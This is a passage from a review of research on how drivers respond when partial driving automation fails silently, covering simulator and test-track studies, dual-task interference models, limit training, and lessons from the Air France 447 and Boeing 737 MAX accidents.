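Tasks that use the eyes and hands seem to do more harm. Mole and colleagues describe a study by Louw and colleagues in which the automation stopped keeping its lane. The only alert was visual, so the failure was silent for a driver looking elsewhere. Drivers with a secondary task that needed their eyes and hands responded more slowly and left their lane more often. Responses were also slower and more variable on straight roads than on curves. A car that stops steering on a curve soon heads for the edge, but on a straight road it may look normal for several seconds.

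### Does silence itself slow the driver?

None of these comparisons shows how much a warning would have helped. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, a project for Safe-D, a US university research centre. They put 64 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car travelling at 65 mph, one second behind another vehicle. After five miles, the lead vehicle either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Each driver did four drives, covering a gentler and a more urgent version of both events. Half the drivers got a sound and a visual takeover request, and half got no warning.

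Urgency strongly affected when drivers took over. The lack of a warning had no statistically significant effect on takeover time or on how close drivers came to a collision, although the typical response was worse without a warning in every scenario.

The experiment does not establish that silent failures are harmless. McDonald and colleagues excluded from their analysis the 11 of 256 drives that ended in a crash, eight involving the stalled car and three the braking vehicle. A crash usually means a very late response or none, so if most of the crashes happened without a warning, excluding them removed part of the effect the experiment was designed to detect. The paper reports the crashes by type of event but not by whether there was a warning. The researchers had also told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused, and they call their findings a "best case scenario" for silent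 failures.

The project then fitted an evidence-accumulation model to the braking responses. The model matched the data more closely than a standard distribution of reaction times did. The best-fitting value of the model parameter *m* was negative, so evidence for braking built up even without looming. Brake lights, the warnings or an expectation of trouble could have that effect. Steering was best described as a quick initial turn followed by smaller corrections. The size of the initial turn depended on looming, so looming seems to affect what drivers do as well as when they do it.

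### Eyes on the object, hands on the wheel

The clearest evidence that drivers can watch a hazard and still leave it to the automation comes from a test track. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three experiments with 106 drivers. Their best-known result concerns 76 of these drivers, 21 of whom crashed while looking at the object they hit. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later analysed those 76 drives in more detail.

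Participants spent 30 minutes in a Volvo XC90 that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat controlled it. The researchers had told participants to supervise throughout and to intervene when needed, because the automation could not handle everything, for example objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 had received classroom training. Reminders appeared when participants looked away for too long, and 30 participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

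At the end of the half hour, participants could briefly see either an inflatable car or a garbage bag from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they reached it. The lead car then blocked their view until it changed lanes, which left them about 3 seconds, or 60 metres. The test car did not brake, steer away or give a warning.

| Crashes | Hands required on the wheel | Hands not required | Total |
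| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflatable car | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 8 of 30 |
| Garbage bag | 4 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 13 of 46 |
| Total | 9 of 30 | 12 of 46 | 21 of 76 |

Overall, 28% of drivers crashed. They hit the inflatable car about as often as the bag, which suggests that the crashes were not just drivers choosing to run over something harmless. Crashes were no less common when drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, at 30% with the rule and 26% without it. But the groups were small, and a rough 95% interval for the rule's effect runs from a reduction of 17 percentage points to an increase of 25, so the rule could still make a worthwhile difference. Pipkorn and colleagues also note that it might help with other failures, such as a sudden steering error.

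Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers crashed because they expected the automation to deal with the object, and it did not. They call this an expectation mismatch. In a follow-up by Gustavsson and colleagues, which Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. About 77% said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised too late.

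Pipkorn and colleagues used video to find when each driver first looked surprised, put a hand on the wheel, steered or braked. They compared 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation's ability to handle the object with 26 who reported low trust.

| Median time before reaching the object | High trust | Low trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Hands on wheel (if not there already) | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
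| Start of steering | 1.1 s | 1.9 s |

High trust delayed drivers' action but did not noticeably delay detection. Both groups reacted to the object at about the same time, but drivers with high trust steered 0.8 seconds later, and all 21 crashes happened in their group. Similarly, drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier for the inflatable car than for the bag, but they did not steer significantly earlier.

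About a third of the drivers who crashed never put a hand on the wheel, nearly half never began to steer, and none braked. The looming prediction model can explain late responses, but it less easily explains why some drivers did nothing at all. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that some were watching the general situation without predicting how quickly the object should appear to grow. Without that prediction, they would not notice a mismatch or accumulate evidence that the automation had failed. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the experiment did not test it.

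The trust ratings also have a weakness, because participants gave them after the event. A driver who has just hit an inflatable car may say "I trusted it" to explain why they did nothing. The low-trust drivers had all avoided the object, and some may have given a low rating because they had just seen the automation fail.

Earlier inattention also played some part. Tivesten and colleagues found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Just before the object first came into view, about 70% of the drivers who later crashed were looking ahead, compared with 86% of the others. Once it was visible, both groups watched it closely. The earlier inattention may have left some drivers with a vague idea of how the car was behaving, or it may have been another result of trusting the car. The crashes show that looking at the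 object in the final seconds was not enough, but they do not show that attention to the road is unimportant.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, found a similar delay in action. Most drivers in manual control acted before they had to. Drivers supervising Level 2 automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision.

### How surprising were these failures?

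The rate at which drivers failed to cope varied widely between experiments. Mole and colleagues' participants left the road in about 0.25% of trials. McDonald and colleagues' drivers crashed in 4% of drives, including those with a warning. The crash rate on the test track was 28%. These rates were higher in the experiments where each person met fewer automation failures, with dozens in the first, four in the second and one on the test track.

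Surprise is the obvious explanation, but the time available also differed. The stalled car in McDonald and colleagues' simulation appeared 5 or 10 seconds before impact, while the object on the test track was fully visible only for the last 3 seconds. No experiment here varied surprise while keeping the time available fixed.

Comparisons within a single study are more useful. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers using adaptive cruise control braked sooner at the second failure than at the first, whereas repetition made no significant difference with ordinary cruise control. One failure apparently changed what drivers expected of the adaptive system. Before the experiment, the researchers had also predicted response times from five earlier studies in which the first emergency was a surprise. Drivers in the experiment responded 0.7 to 0.9 seconds sooner than predicted. They had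 already completed a drive with several braking events, always where the road narrowed to one lane, and were probably expecting another. An owner without this preparation would probably respond later to a silent failure.

It is uncertain how much later drivers respond when they do not expect a failure. In research on takeover requests, people who did not see a takeover coming responded about a second later. Mole and colleagues added that second to their own results and applied them to a car that stops turning on an ordinary bend. In this projection, more than 75% of failures ended with the car leaving its lane. The examples were a rural bend at 60 mph, where the car would cross the lane edge in 1.6 seconds, and a motorway bend at 70 mph, where it would do so in 2.7 seconds. The projection assumes that surprise delays the response by a full second however urgent the failure is. Participants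 responded faster to more urgent failures, so the delay from surprise may be shorter on the rural bend.

Simulators also differ from cars in ways that can slow drivers' responses. Mole and colleagues' simulator did not move and had no engine or road noise, so participants could neither feel nor hear the car change direction. The test track had real motion, but also a safety driver and a researcher in the back seat, so participants could reasonably have assumed that somebody would prevent a collision. An owner alone on a motorway could not assume that and might respond earlier.

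### Would owners do better?

Most of these participants had little or no everyday experience with the technology. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues excluded people who used adaptive cruise control in their own cars, and McDonald and colleagues excluded anyone who had driven a car with automation. Only 17 of Mole and colleagues' 20 participants held a UK driving licence, so the other three may not have had a licence at all.

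An owner who has felt the car slow for traffic hundreds of times has a better idea of when braking normally begins. In the earlier calculation, a driver who knew that a working car always starts braking within one second would recognise the failure after one second, however much they had trusted the car until then. This knowledge would help when a van ahead brakes, which resembles everyday traffic, but much less when the vehicle ahead is stationary, because the owner may wrongly expect the car to respond as usual.

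Owners also see their cars make minor mistakes, such as drifting towards an exit or braking for no reason. These mistakes could keep trust low, and nobody who reported low trust crashed on the test track. But months without a serious failure could encourage the complacency found in laboratory studies of monitoring. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues call for naturalistic studies of drivers who experience a failure after using the automation for a long time. Such studies would show whether experience helps drivers judge more accurately when the car should brake or just makes them more confident that it will.

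## Why judging the system and avoiding the hazard can delay each other

A driver who is still working out whether the car will brake may be slower to decide what to do about the vehicle ahead. Psychologists call this delay dual-task interference. They have measured it mainly with simpler pairs of tasks, but in the driving experiments most similar to this situation, it delayed braking by about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. That matters when a hazard appears late, though a driver who waits to see whether the car will act can lose several times as much time.

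### Choosing one response at a time

When people have to respond quickly to two signals in close succession, they usually respond slowly to the second, and the delay grows as the signals get closer together. This is the psychological refractory period effect. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, reviewed the experiments on it and concluded that people can generally choose only one response at a time. While choosing a response, they can still see or hear another signal, or carry out a movement they have already chosen. Pashler compares this "central bottleneck" to a bank with a single teller, where a waiting customer can fill in a deposit slip but cannot do business until the customer in front has finished.

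To calculate the delay, divide each task into perception (A), decision (B) and movement (C). Let task 1 be judging whether the automation is working and task 2 be braking for the hazard. The stimulus onset asynchrony, or SOA, is the time from the start of the signal for task 1 to the start of the signal for task 2. The braking response time, measured from the moment the hazard appears, is then

RT2 = max(A1 + B1 − SOA, A2) + B2 + C2

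where "max" means the larger of the two values. The driver cannot start deciding about the hazard until they have both perceived it and finished deciding about the automation.

In an invented example, a driver takes 150 milliseconds to perceive what the automation is doing and 400 to judge it. The driver takes 200 milliseconds to perceive a hazard, 200 to choose to brake, and 300 to move the foot, so with nothing else to think about, the driver brakes after 700 milliseconds. If both signals arrive together, the driver has perceived the hazard by 200 milliseconds but, because of the bottleneck, can't start choosing to brake until the judgment about the automation ends at 550. This 350-millisecond wait delays braking to 1,050 milliseconds. If the automation signal comes 200 milliseconds before the hazard, the delay falls to 150 milliseconds, and with a gap of 350 milliseconds it disappears.

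The order of the decisions matters a great deal. If a driver deals with the hazard first, they still brake after the usual 700 milliseconds, but they finish judging the automation at 800 milliseconds instead of 550. That delay does no harm because the driver is already braking.

The model also implies that some kinds of difficulty delay braking more than others. If judging the automation takes 100 milliseconds longer, braking starts 100 milliseconds later. Extra time spent choosing between braking and swerving also delays braking by the same amount. But if the hazard is harder to see, the driver can take up to 350 milliseconds longer to perceive it without braking any later, because the decision about it has to wait anyway.

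Pashler describes experiments that support these predictions. In one, participants answered the first signal with either one key press or three. Three presses took 489 milliseconds longer than one but delayed the spoken answer to the other signal by only 64 milliseconds, so most of the movement overlapped with the other task. In another, researchers made the later choice harder by scrambling the rule that linked shapes to keys. This slowed responses by about 60 milliseconds, regardless of the gap between the signals. People were also almost as accurate at searching a briefly flashed display for a green T while choosing a response to a tone as they were some time afterwards.

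Like choosing a movement, retrieving a fact from memory and comparing the widths of two nearly identical boxes seem to occupy the bottleneck. Judging the automation also relies on memory and comparison, so it is probably more like these tasks than like spotting a T.

### Braking during another task

Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006), in *Central interference in driving*, tested whether the bottleneck affects something as familiar as braking. Forty students followed a car in a simulator and had to brake as soon as its brake lights came on. Occasionally they also had to report whether a light in the car's rear window had flashed, or a tone had sounded, once or twice. They answered by pressing a key on the steering wheel or by saying "one" or "two".

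Participants braked 174 milliseconds later when the braking task and a second task began together than when the tasks began 350 milliseconds apart, according to *'Hands free' isn't mind free* (2006), the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study. At 65 mph, a car covers about 5 metres in that time. The delay was just as long when the second task was to answer a tone aloud, which left participants' eyes and hands free for driving.

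In *The existence and impact of the Psychological Refractory Period effect*, Hibberd, Jamson and Carsten (2012) found a delay of exactly the same size with 48 drivers at the University of Leeds. The drivers travelled at 40 mph, 1.5 seconds behind another vehicle, and sometimes had to identify a coloured rectangle, a tone or a vibration of the steering wheel just before that vehicle braked. They took 1,096 milliseconds on average to brake when the two events coincided. They braked sooner as the gap between the events grew to 350 milliseconds, but longer gaps made little further difference.

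The agreement is encouraging, but 174 milliseconds is the difference between response times at two gaps, so it does not show how much slower people were than with braking alone. When the extra task came 450 milliseconds or more before the braking event, Hibberd and colleagues' drivers braked faster than with no extra task. The vehicle ahead braked after half of the extra signals, and drivers had probably learned to treat them as a warning. Some of the 174 milliseconds may therefore come from early warning speeding up responses at the longer gaps.

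Hibberd and colleagues also asked participants to respond to the tasks in the order they arrived, so participants had to do the extra task before braking. Drivers on the road are free to abandon the other task and brake immediately, but they may not manage to. In a simulator, even drivers told to put braking first and ignore the other task often responded to that task before braking.

Pressing a brake pedal at a known signal involves little choice. Pashler separates such "simple" responses from choices between alternatives because surprise about a signal's timing affects simple responses more, and because an earlier signal can slow them even when it needs no response. Some of the delay in braking could therefore come from disrupted readiness rather than from one decision waiting for another.

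Some effects of an extra task outlast the bottleneck. Asuako, Stojan and colleagues (2025), in *Multitasking*, describe two earlier simulator studies in which extra tasks affected braking for up to 11.5 seconds, possibly because changing tasks requires a person to discard one set of goals and rules and load another. Asuako and colleagues had 43 people drive while typing numbers or arguing for and against a proposition, either in blocks of the same task or in mixed order. Mixing the tasks did not make driving worse, which is evidence against the idea that switching adds to the impairment, but the main measures were speed and lane position and did not include emergency braking. A driver who put down a phone ten seconds ago may still brake more slowly than one who had not been using a phone.

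### Competition between similar tasks

The bottleneck model makes timing the main cause of interference. Multiple resource theory makes it depend on how demanding the tasks are and how much they have in common. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, proposes that the mind has several partly separate supplies of processing capacity, divided in four ways:

- perceiving and thinking, as opposed to choosing and carrying out actions;
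- spatial information, as opposed to verbal;
- hearing, as opposed to sight;
- within sight, the detailed central vision used for reading and recognising objects, as opposed to the wider vision used for orientation and movement.

Two tasks should interfere more if they draw on the same mental resources. A simple version of the theory scores each task's demand as 0 if automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult. It adds the two scores, plus one point for each of the four divisions on which the tasks overlap, to give a total interference score from 0 to 8.

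Judging the automation and judging the hazard overlap about as much as two tasks can, because both are perceptual, spatial and visual, and both need central vision. If both are easy, the pair gets a rough interference score of 6. Judging the hazard during an easy phone conversation scores only 3, because the conversation is verbal and heard rather than seen. By this measure, judging the automation, which is part of a Level 2 driver's job, could interfere with avoiding a crash more than a phone call would.

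Wickens reports a test of a similar formula in a driving simulator, with three levels of road difficulty and three ways of presenting an extra task. The formula accounted for 98% of the variation in how much the extra task impaired responses to unexpected hazards, but there were only nine combinations to explain, so the result is less impressive than the percentage suggests. The formula predicted lane keeping poorly, partly because drivers protected their steering at the expense of the other task. Wickens intends the model for comparing designs and does not claim that it predicts how long a driver will take.

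The braking experiments give the theory mixed support. Levy and colleagues found the same delay whether the extra task used sight and hands or hearing and speech, as a central bottleneck would imply. Hibberd and colleagues' results look more like competition for shared resources:

| Extra task | Extra braking delay when the tasks coincided | Distance travelled at 70 mph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See a colour, press a paddle | 291 ms | 9.1 m |
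| Hear a tone, press a paddle | 257 ms | 8.0 m |
| See a colour, answer aloud | 223 ms | 7.0 m |
| Feel a vibration, press a paddle | 163 ms | 5.1 m |
| Hear a tone, answer aloud | 96 ms | 3.0 m |
| Feel a vibration, answer aloud | 95 ms | 3.0 m |

The pattern fits Wickens's theory, since braking for a car ahead is itself a visual and manual task. But each group had only about eight drivers, and the differences in delay between groups were not statistically significant. The evidence for a general slowing was firmer. Drivers took 1,052 milliseconds to brake after visual tasks and 921 after auditory ones, and this difference persisted even when the tasks were a second apart.

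Wickens treats the bottleneck as a special case of multiple resource theory in which the capacity for choosing responses is so small that tasks must take turns. A third possibility is that people work on both decisions at once, but more slowly. Suppose the driver in the invented example splits their capacity equally whenever both decisions are under way. Each decision would then delay the other by 200 milliseconds, so the driver would finish judging the automation at 750 milliseconds instead of 550 and would brake after 900 milliseconds, which is still sooner than with a strict queue.

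*Dual-Task Interference in a Simulated Driving Environment* (Abbas-Zadeh, Hossein-Zadeh and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) reports signs that two tasks both share mental capacity and queue for it. Twenty people used a keyboard to steer a simulated car between traffic cones that appeared in the next lane, while also identifying pictures as faces or scenes. When the two tasks came close together, participants gathered evidence more slowly and had an extra delay outside the decision itself. When they could not predict which task would come first, they sometimes responded out of order, and the time between the tasks had less effect. People evidently have some control over which task they do first, which could help a driver facing a hazard.

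### Does mental load slow practised braking?

A more serious objection concerns the braking task itself. Engström, Markkula, Victor and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, reviewed the literature and proposed the cognitive control hypothesis, which is that mental load impairs the parts of driving that need deliberate control but not automatic responses. A response becomes automatic when a person has practised it many times and the same situation has always called for the same action.

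On this view, braking at the sight of brake lights is less automatic than it looks. Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses*, point out that drivers often see brake lights without needing to brake, so an instruction to brake as soon as the lights come on creates a new task that takes deliberate effort. Strong looming, by contrast, nearly always means that the driver has to brake or steer. Levy and colleagues took their result to show that even a well-practised action suffers from interference, but if the hypothesis is right, they were measuring an unusual version of that action.

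The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from experiments that removed the advance cue. In a simulator study by Muttart and colleagues, the car ahead braked without brake lights, and mental load affected drivers' braking only when there had been a cue further up the road. Baumann and colleagues hid an obstacle behind a bend and found that load slowed drivers who could have used a warning sign to prepare, but not drivers who had no sign and reacted to the obstacle itself. Mantzke and Keinath found that load slowed responses to an artificial signal but not to pedestrians who appeared suddenly.

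The hypothesis could also explain why estimates of the delay vary so much, from about 50 to 1,500 milliseconds. Engström and colleagues describe an analysis of ten comparisons from studies in which the car ahead braked. They relate average response time in milliseconds to headway, the gap in seconds between the two cars when braking began:

without load: response time = 445 × headway + 286

with load: response time = 882 × headway − 112

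Cognitive load adds only 39 milliseconds to response time at a headway of one second, but 476 at two seconds. At a short headway, the car ahead starts to loom almost at once, so all drivers respond quickly. At a longer headway, drivers without the load can respond to the brake lights, while those under load respond only when the looming becomes strong.

Engström and colleagues built this idea into an evidence-accumulation model:

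d*A*/d*t* = *w*L × looming + *w*b × brake light + *c* + noise

Here, looming is the rate at which the visual angle of the car ahead grows, *w*L and *w*b set how much each cue counts, and *c* is the boost from deliberate control. The researchers set *c* to zero for drivers under load, and their best fit for other drivers was 0.41. The model reproduced the larger effect of load at longer headways. This shows that the hypothesis could produce the pattern, but the researchers fitted the model to the same averages it was meant to explain. They also estimated some of the headways because the original studies did not report them fully. The best-fitting weight for the brake light was slightly negative, which conflicts with the model's premise that brake lights encourage braking.

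The experiments that found no delay are also inconclusive. They rule out only delays large enough for them to detect, and one of 0.1 or 0.2 seconds is easy to miss. Mole and colleagues' silent steering failures are a possible counterexample, since counting letters seemed to slow their participants by about 0.1 seconds, though the estimate was uncertain. The results of Levy and colleagues and of Hibberd and colleagues do not settle the question either. At Hibberd and colleagues' headway of 1.5 seconds, the two equations give a delay of about 0.26 seconds, which is close to the delay they observed. An experiment that varied both the headway and the timing of the extra task would distinguish better between the explanations.

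If the hypothesis is broadly right, a driver under mental load should still be able to brake in time, but should find it harder to judge whether the automation is about to act. When the fitted model is applied to the motorway example without noise, a driver relying on looming alone brakes about 1.6 seconds after the stopped vehicle appears, which is soon enough to stop. Load should impair the judgement about the automation because few drivers have practised it in an emergency, and on almost every previous occasion the right response was to do nothing.

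Automation may also weaken the driver's practised response. In an ordinary car, the driver consistently has to slow down in response to looming. With adaptive cruise control, the driver sees moderate looming many times a day while the car slows itself. After a year of this, braking for a closing gap may become less automatic. Engström and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from their account of how automatic responses develop. Very strong looming might still trigger the driver's braking response, since the car should rarely let it occur, but by then there may be too little time to stop.

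### One decision or two?

All of these experiments gave people two largely unrelated tasks. A driver approaching a stopped vehicle has two closely connected judgements to make, or possibly only one, because "There is a stopped car and we aren't slowing" can be a single observation that calls for a single action. The driver gets the evidence for both parts by looking at the same object, and Wickens notes that people can sometimes combine tasks more easily when they concern different features of one object. Pashler also reports that an earlier signal delays a choice task very little if the person doesn't have to respond to that signal. Judging the automation requires no movement of its own, so it might not delay braking at all.

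A driver who skips the judgement about the automation and simply brakes takes 700 milliseconds in the invented example.

In the worst case, the driver sees the hazard, then judges whether the car will deal with it, and only then chooses what to do. The judging can't overlap with seeing the hazard because it starts only afterwards. The driver brakes after 200 + 400 + 200 + 300 = 1,100 milliseconds, slightly later than the bottleneck formula gives for two signals that arrive together.

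A judgement can delay a person's next response even when it requires no movement. Pashler discusses experiments in which people pressed a key for some signals and did nothing for others, then responded to a further signal. Some participants were almost as slow after deciding to do nothing as after pressing the key, while others were hardly slowed at all, and these differences between people were consistent. Deciding that the car is handling the situation is also a decision to do nothing, so it may delay some drivers and not others.

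No experiment described here directly measured interference between these two judgements. A researcher could compare drivers told to brake for every stopped vehicle with drivers told to brake only if the car does not. The car's braking would have to be due as soon as the stopped vehicle came into view, so that time spent judging was not confused with time spent waiting.

Still, the bottleneck clears in under half a second, so it cannot account for most of the delay that drivers show when automation fails. In Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues' study, drivers braked about 1.7 seconds later with failed adaptive cruise control than with ordinary cruise control, roughly ten times the delay that Levy and colleagues measured. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, some drivers watched an object for about three seconds and never steered or braked. Expecting the car to act can produce delays like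 these.

### What waiting costs

In the motorway example, waiting to see whether the car will act delays the driver much more than interference does. At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), a car braking at 0.8 g, slightly harder than in the earlier calculations, needs about 62 metres to stop. If a stopped vehicle first becomes visible at 150 metres, the driver has about 88 metres, or 2.8 seconds, before braking must begin. An interference delay of 0.35 seconds uses an eighth of that time and leaves 2.45 seconds. Waiting 1.5 seconds to see whether the car will act uses more than half and leaves 1.3 seconds.

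The driver also needs time to see the vehicle, decide and move a foot to the brake. The table includes an assumed 1.5 seconds for this, plus any delay. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Braking starts after | Time left when braking starts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No delay | 1.5 s | 1.3 s | Stops with 41 m to spare |
| 0.35 s of interference | 1.85 s | 0.95 s | Stops with 30 m to spare |
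| 1.5 s wait | 3.0 s | 0.2 s too late | Hits the vehicle at about 22 mph |
| Interference and wait | 3.35 s | 0.55 s too late | Hits the vehicle at about 37 mph |

With 150 metres of visibility, interference on its own doesn't affect whether the car stops in time. It matters much more when the driver has no time to spare. If the vehicle becomes visible at only 100 metres, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to brake hits it at about 27 mph. An extra 0.35 seconds raises the impact speed to about 40 mph, because the car travels at full speed during the delay. If the driver instead waits 1.5 seconds before starting to respond, and then takes the usual 1.5 seconds to brake, the car has barely begun to slow down and hits the vehicle at about 66 mph.

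Waiting probably delays braking less than the table shows if the driver uses the time well. Someone who has recognised the vehicle and moved a foot over the brake while waiting only has to press the pedal. If that takes another 0.3 seconds, braking starts after 1.8 seconds and the car stops with about 31 metres to spare. The high-trust drivers in Pipkorn and colleagues' analysis generally did not prepare this way, since they typically put their hands on the wheel only just before they began to steer.

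## Identifying what failed: evidence from drivers and pilots

A driver can usually brake for a stopped vehicle without knowing why the automation missed it, and trying to find out takes time. At 70 mph, a driver who starts braking hard 1.5 seconds after the vehicle comes into view at 150 metres stops about 41 metres short of it. If the driver first spends one more second working out the cause, the margin falls to 9 metres, and with two more seconds the car hits the vehicle at just over 40 mph.

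So identifying the fault during the emergency makes sense only if knowing it could change what the driver does next, for example when only some of the automation's functions have stopped.

### Knowing which functions are active

Partial automation combines functions that can switch off separately. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, describes a simulated car of this type at the University of Toronto. Pressing the brake cancelled only adaptive cruise control, and turning the wheel by 5 degrees cancelled only lane keeping. A driver who steered round an obstacle and did nothing else would still have cruise control on, set to hold 50 mph.

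A driver can also expect a function to keep working after it has stopped, even when no component has broken. In an example with invented figures, a driver following another car at 70 mph, two seconds behind, taps the brake and cancels cruise control without realising it. The car ahead then slows at 2 metres per second squared. The driver expects their own car to match it, but it is only coasting and slows at 0.5 metres per second squared. After six seconds, the gap has shrunk from 63 metres to 36 and the car is closing at 20 mph.

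Researchers call this mode confusion, which means believing a system is in one state when it is in another. A driver can also have a faulty mental model, meaning a wrong understanding of what the system can do and how it behaves. Someone may know cruise control is on but wrongly believe it will brake for a stationary vehicle. A clear dashboard light can show whether cruise control is on, but it can't correct a mistake about what the sensors detect. Such mistakes may persist despite direct instruction, as they did for nearly all the drivers who crashed on the Volvo test track.

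In informal trials to adjust her simulator, Hopkins found that during unexpected failures, participants forgot to press the button that switched off lane keeping, so she let them switch it off by turning the wheel. When a very small turn was enough, they often switched it off by accident as they put their hands on the wheel. When it took 6 degrees or slightly more, they struggled to override the system and often oversteered into the oncoming lane. The trials show how hard it is to design a control that a driver can operate in an emergency but will not operate by mistake, although they don't show how common such errors are among owners.

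### Predictable and unpredictable failures

Hopkins's main experiment tested whether drivers respond better when they can see the reason for a failure in advance. She recruited 36 drivers aged 25 to 30 who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping, and taught them the limits of both. They learned, for example, that cruise control had only 30% of the car's braking power, worked badly in poor weather, did not detect pedestrians or motorcycles, and could fail for no visible reason. They recited the limits from memory, then judged whether the system could handle situations shown in pictures. In a practice drive, they experienced one failure with a visible cause and one without.

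The drivers then followed another vehicle along a rural road at 50 mph and could choose to do a word-matching task on a tablet beside them. In the predictable failure, the car followed the line at the road's edge into a right-turn lane at an intersection instead of going straight. A sign marked the intersection 184 metres ahead, about eight seconds away. In the unpredictable failure, the car veered right on a straight road.

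Without any warning display, drivers put their hands on the wheel 1.85 seconds sooner on average for the predictable failure, and they used the tablet 36% less as they approached it. But only about a third of them had their hands on the wheel before the failure, and about one in nine had taken over, even though they had learned about this limit, practised it and passed a sign for the intersection.

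Hopkins suggests that drivers waited because the failure was not dangerous. They knew from practice that nothing terrible would happen if the car entered the turn lane, so they could wait to see what it did. This is plausible, and it means that drivers may act earlier than they did in the experiment if waiting could kill them. But the test-track crashes show that people also wait when there is an object straight ahead.

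The evidence on takeover time is less clear. Hopkins found no statistically significant difference, although her raw averages were about 0.6 seconds after the start of the predictable failure and 1.2 seconds after the start of the unpredictable one. DeGuzman, Hopkins and Donmez (2020), in *Driver Takeover Performance and Monitoring Behavior with Driving Automation*, reported a similar comparison with 18 drivers, who took over 0.51 seconds faster when the automation reached a known limit than when it malfunctioned. At 50 mph, a car travels about 11 metres in that time. The drivers also spent more time looking at the road, and less at the secondary task, before the known limit. The two sets of results agree better than the significance tests suggest, but they may not be independent, because Donmez supervised Hopkins's thesis and the experiments are very similar.

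DeGuzman and colleagues define the two kinds of failure by what the system's designers knew, which is not always what the driver knows. For example, Ford's engineers knew about their cruise control's 65 mph limit, but owners could not learn of it from the manual. To predict a failure, a driver must know the limit and notice that the car is about to reach it. Hopkins had planned a second predictable failure, at an intersection with a left turn, but dropped it from the main analysis because participants could not see it coming. If drivers who have just studied a system's limits can miss a failure that a researcher designed to be predictable, manufacturers should be careful about assuming that owners will recognise one.

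### Learning the limits in advance

If drivers know where the system fails, they can do much of the diagnosis before the journey starts. A driver who knows that the car ignores stationary vehicles at 70 mph only has to recognise that a vehicle is stationary, and has no reason to wait and see whether the car brakes.

Hopkins's experiment can't show how much training helps, because she trained everyone. *Improving Drivers' Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails* (Ebadi, 2020) compared a computer-based training programme with a user manual and with placebo training. The programme put drivers in situations where they made safety-related mistakes, explained how to avoid them, and let them practise until they had mastered the skill. In a driving simulator, these drivers were more aware of the situation than drivers in either of the other groups, and took back control more successfully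 when the automation reached its limits.

The comparison with the manual is more useful because cars come with a manual. Practice probably works better because a driver has to connect a fact about the system with a view of the road and a movement of the hands or feet, not just recall it. This kind of simulator test can't show whether an owner would still make that connection after a year in which the car had handled everything.

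Knowing a system's limit can also draw a driver's attention to the wrong place. Hopkins describes an experiment by Dogan and colleagues on a traffic-jam system that worked only up to a certain speed. Drivers who knew the limit checked their speed more as they approached it, but they did not take over any better, possibly because they were looking down at the dashboard. In another study she reviews, by Naujoks and colleagues, the automation failed because of a sharp bend or missing or temporary lane markings. The cause made no difference to how well drivers took over. Nobody had told these drivers about the system's limits, and they did not understand the reason for the takeover request.

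Training cannot tell a driver when a radar will fail, or whether the data on a particular unlit vehicle will reach the threshold for braking. A long list of exceptions is also hard to remember at 70 mph. A broader rule, such as assuming that the car will never brake for anything stationary, would cover a failed sensor, a software limit and an unmet threshold. That assumption would often be false and would cause some unnecessary braking, but it would lead the driver to take the right action in the cases that matter most. None of these studies tested a rule this simple.

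### Flying first and diagnosing later

Airlines have long trained pilots to act before they fully understand a fault. The usual maxim, "aviate, navigate, communicate", puts control of the aircraft first. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigators' account of the loss of Air France flight 447, describes the same order. After an autopilot disconnects, the crew should fly manually and stabilise the flight path, and only then look for the information they need to understand the problem.

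For some emergencies, pilots also memorise the first few actions. One example is a runaway stabiliser, in which the horizontal surface at the tail keeps moving and pushes the nose up or down. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, move two switches to cut off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and then adjust the stabiliser by hand. As with braking for a stopped vehicle, the same response works for many causes, so the pilots do not need to know whether a switch, a computer or a sensor caused the movement.

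Memorised actions still require limited diagnosis, since the pilots have to recognise which emergency they are in. BEA argues that crews should practise calling for the right procedure until it becomes an automatic response to the symptom, whether or not they fully understand the problem. The weakness of this approach is that a real failure may not look like the one the crew practised.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

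Two crashes of the 737 MAX 8 exposed that weakness. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compared what Boeing had assumed about pilots with what happened on these flights.

The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, moved the stabiliser to lower the nose when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

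Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and counteract it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately relieve the extra force on the column and follow their memorised procedures. To test pilots' responses in a simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. The pilots could feel the heavier column, see the trim wheel turning and notice the nose going down.

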